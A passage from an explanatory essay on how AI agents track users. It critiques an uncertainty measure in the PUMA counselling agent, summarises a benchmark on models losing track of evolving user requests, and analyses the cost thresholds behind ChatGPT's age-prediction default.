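PUMA's measure of uncertainty is also flawed. Information gain is the uncertainty before the client's reply minus the expected uncertainty after it, but PUMA scores actions only by the second term, assuming that the first varies little between them. If the first term does vary, a message that the agent expects to push every client into the same stage will score well even though the agent learns nothing from the reply. The classroom tutor's entropy reward had a similar fault. Tests with the simulated clients can't establish how much this matters in practice, because those clients become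 readier to change when the counsellor's words resemble sentences in their profiles. Real clients may resist even when the counsellor mentions all the right topics.

### Requests that change

*LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* tests changes that are much easier to notice, because the user states them. It builds each conversation backwards from a problem with a known answer, adding made-up earlier requests that lead up to it. The conversation always ends with the original problem, so the known answer still applies. In the main test, the user adds details twice, revises details twice and switches tasks twice.

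GPT 5.5 solved 99% of school mathematics problems when it received them in a single message and 80.5% when the request evolved. Its score fell from 80% to 71% on database queries, from 65% to 57% on web research and from 86% to 80% on software tasks. In mathematics, switching tasks lowered the score most. It scored 87.5% with two switches and no other changes, compared with 97% after two revisions and 96% after two added details.

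Part of the problem is that models lose track of what the user wants. When asked for the user's current request in the mathematics conversations, GPT 5.1 was right 98% of the time after two added details and 96% after two revisions, but only 82% after two switches. The rest of the problem is that models fail to act on the right request even when they are given it. On database queries with task switches, GPT 5.5 scored 65%, compared with 80% when it received a single message. Restating the correct current request at every turn raised its score to 75%, which recovered about two thirds of the loss.

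Some losses had little to do with either. GPT 5.1 solved none of the evolving software tasks, mainly because it reached the limit of 100 tool calls per turn.

These users introduce a new task with phrases such as "Now let's think about this", so an exact updater has little to infer. A child who has lost interest in stories but doesn't say so gives weaker evidence. The benchmark therefore shows that models can lose track of changes that users announce, but it doesn't measure how well they detect unannounced ones.

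### Costs belong in the choice of action

Some mistakes about a user do more harm than others. An agent should account for that when it chooses how to act, rather than by shifting its estimate of who the user is. OpenAI's ChatGPT faces such a decision when it estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), the system uses the age of the account, the times of day when the person is active, usage patterns and the person's stated age. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* also lists the general topics people discuss. When the system isn't confident or lacks information, OpenAI defaults to the under-18 experience and lets adults verify their age.

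This default is a rule about what to do, and it doesn't require the system to believe that the user is probably a minor. Let p be the probability that the user is under 18. Restricting the account has an expected cost of (1 − p) · C_adult, where C_adult is the harm of restricting an adult. Leaving it unrestricted has an expected cost of p · C_minor, where C_minor is the harm of giving a minor the adult version. Restricting is better when

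p > C_adult / (C_adult + C_minor).

If giving a minor the unrestricted version is nine times as bad as restricting an adult, the threshold for restricting an account is a 0.10 probability that its user is a minor. An account with a 20% chance of belonging to a minor should then get the restricted version, although its user is probably an adult.

A designer could get the same result by multiplying the odds of "minor" by nine and restricting every account above 0.5. The 20% account would then show 69%. That works for this one decision, but it makes the number misleading for any other use. If the company also had to decide whether to email a parent, and a mistake in either direction was equally bad, it would send the email at the inflated 69% when the true probability of 20% was too low to justify it. Weakening the update is no substitute for a threshold either, because it would make the system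 slower to recognize both adults and minors.

The option to verify age also affects the threshold. An adult who can remove the restrictions with a quick selfie is harmed less by a mistake, which lowers C_adult and justifies restricting more accounts. But TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults who ended up in teen mode and saw the age check as an invasion of privacy. Designers should count that harm too.

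The system has also misclassified about 12% of minors as adults, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. That figure alone can't show whether the system's beliefs were wrong or the threshold was too high. To find out, OpenAI would have to take, for example, the accounts it gives a 20% chance of belonging to minors and check whether a fifth of them do.
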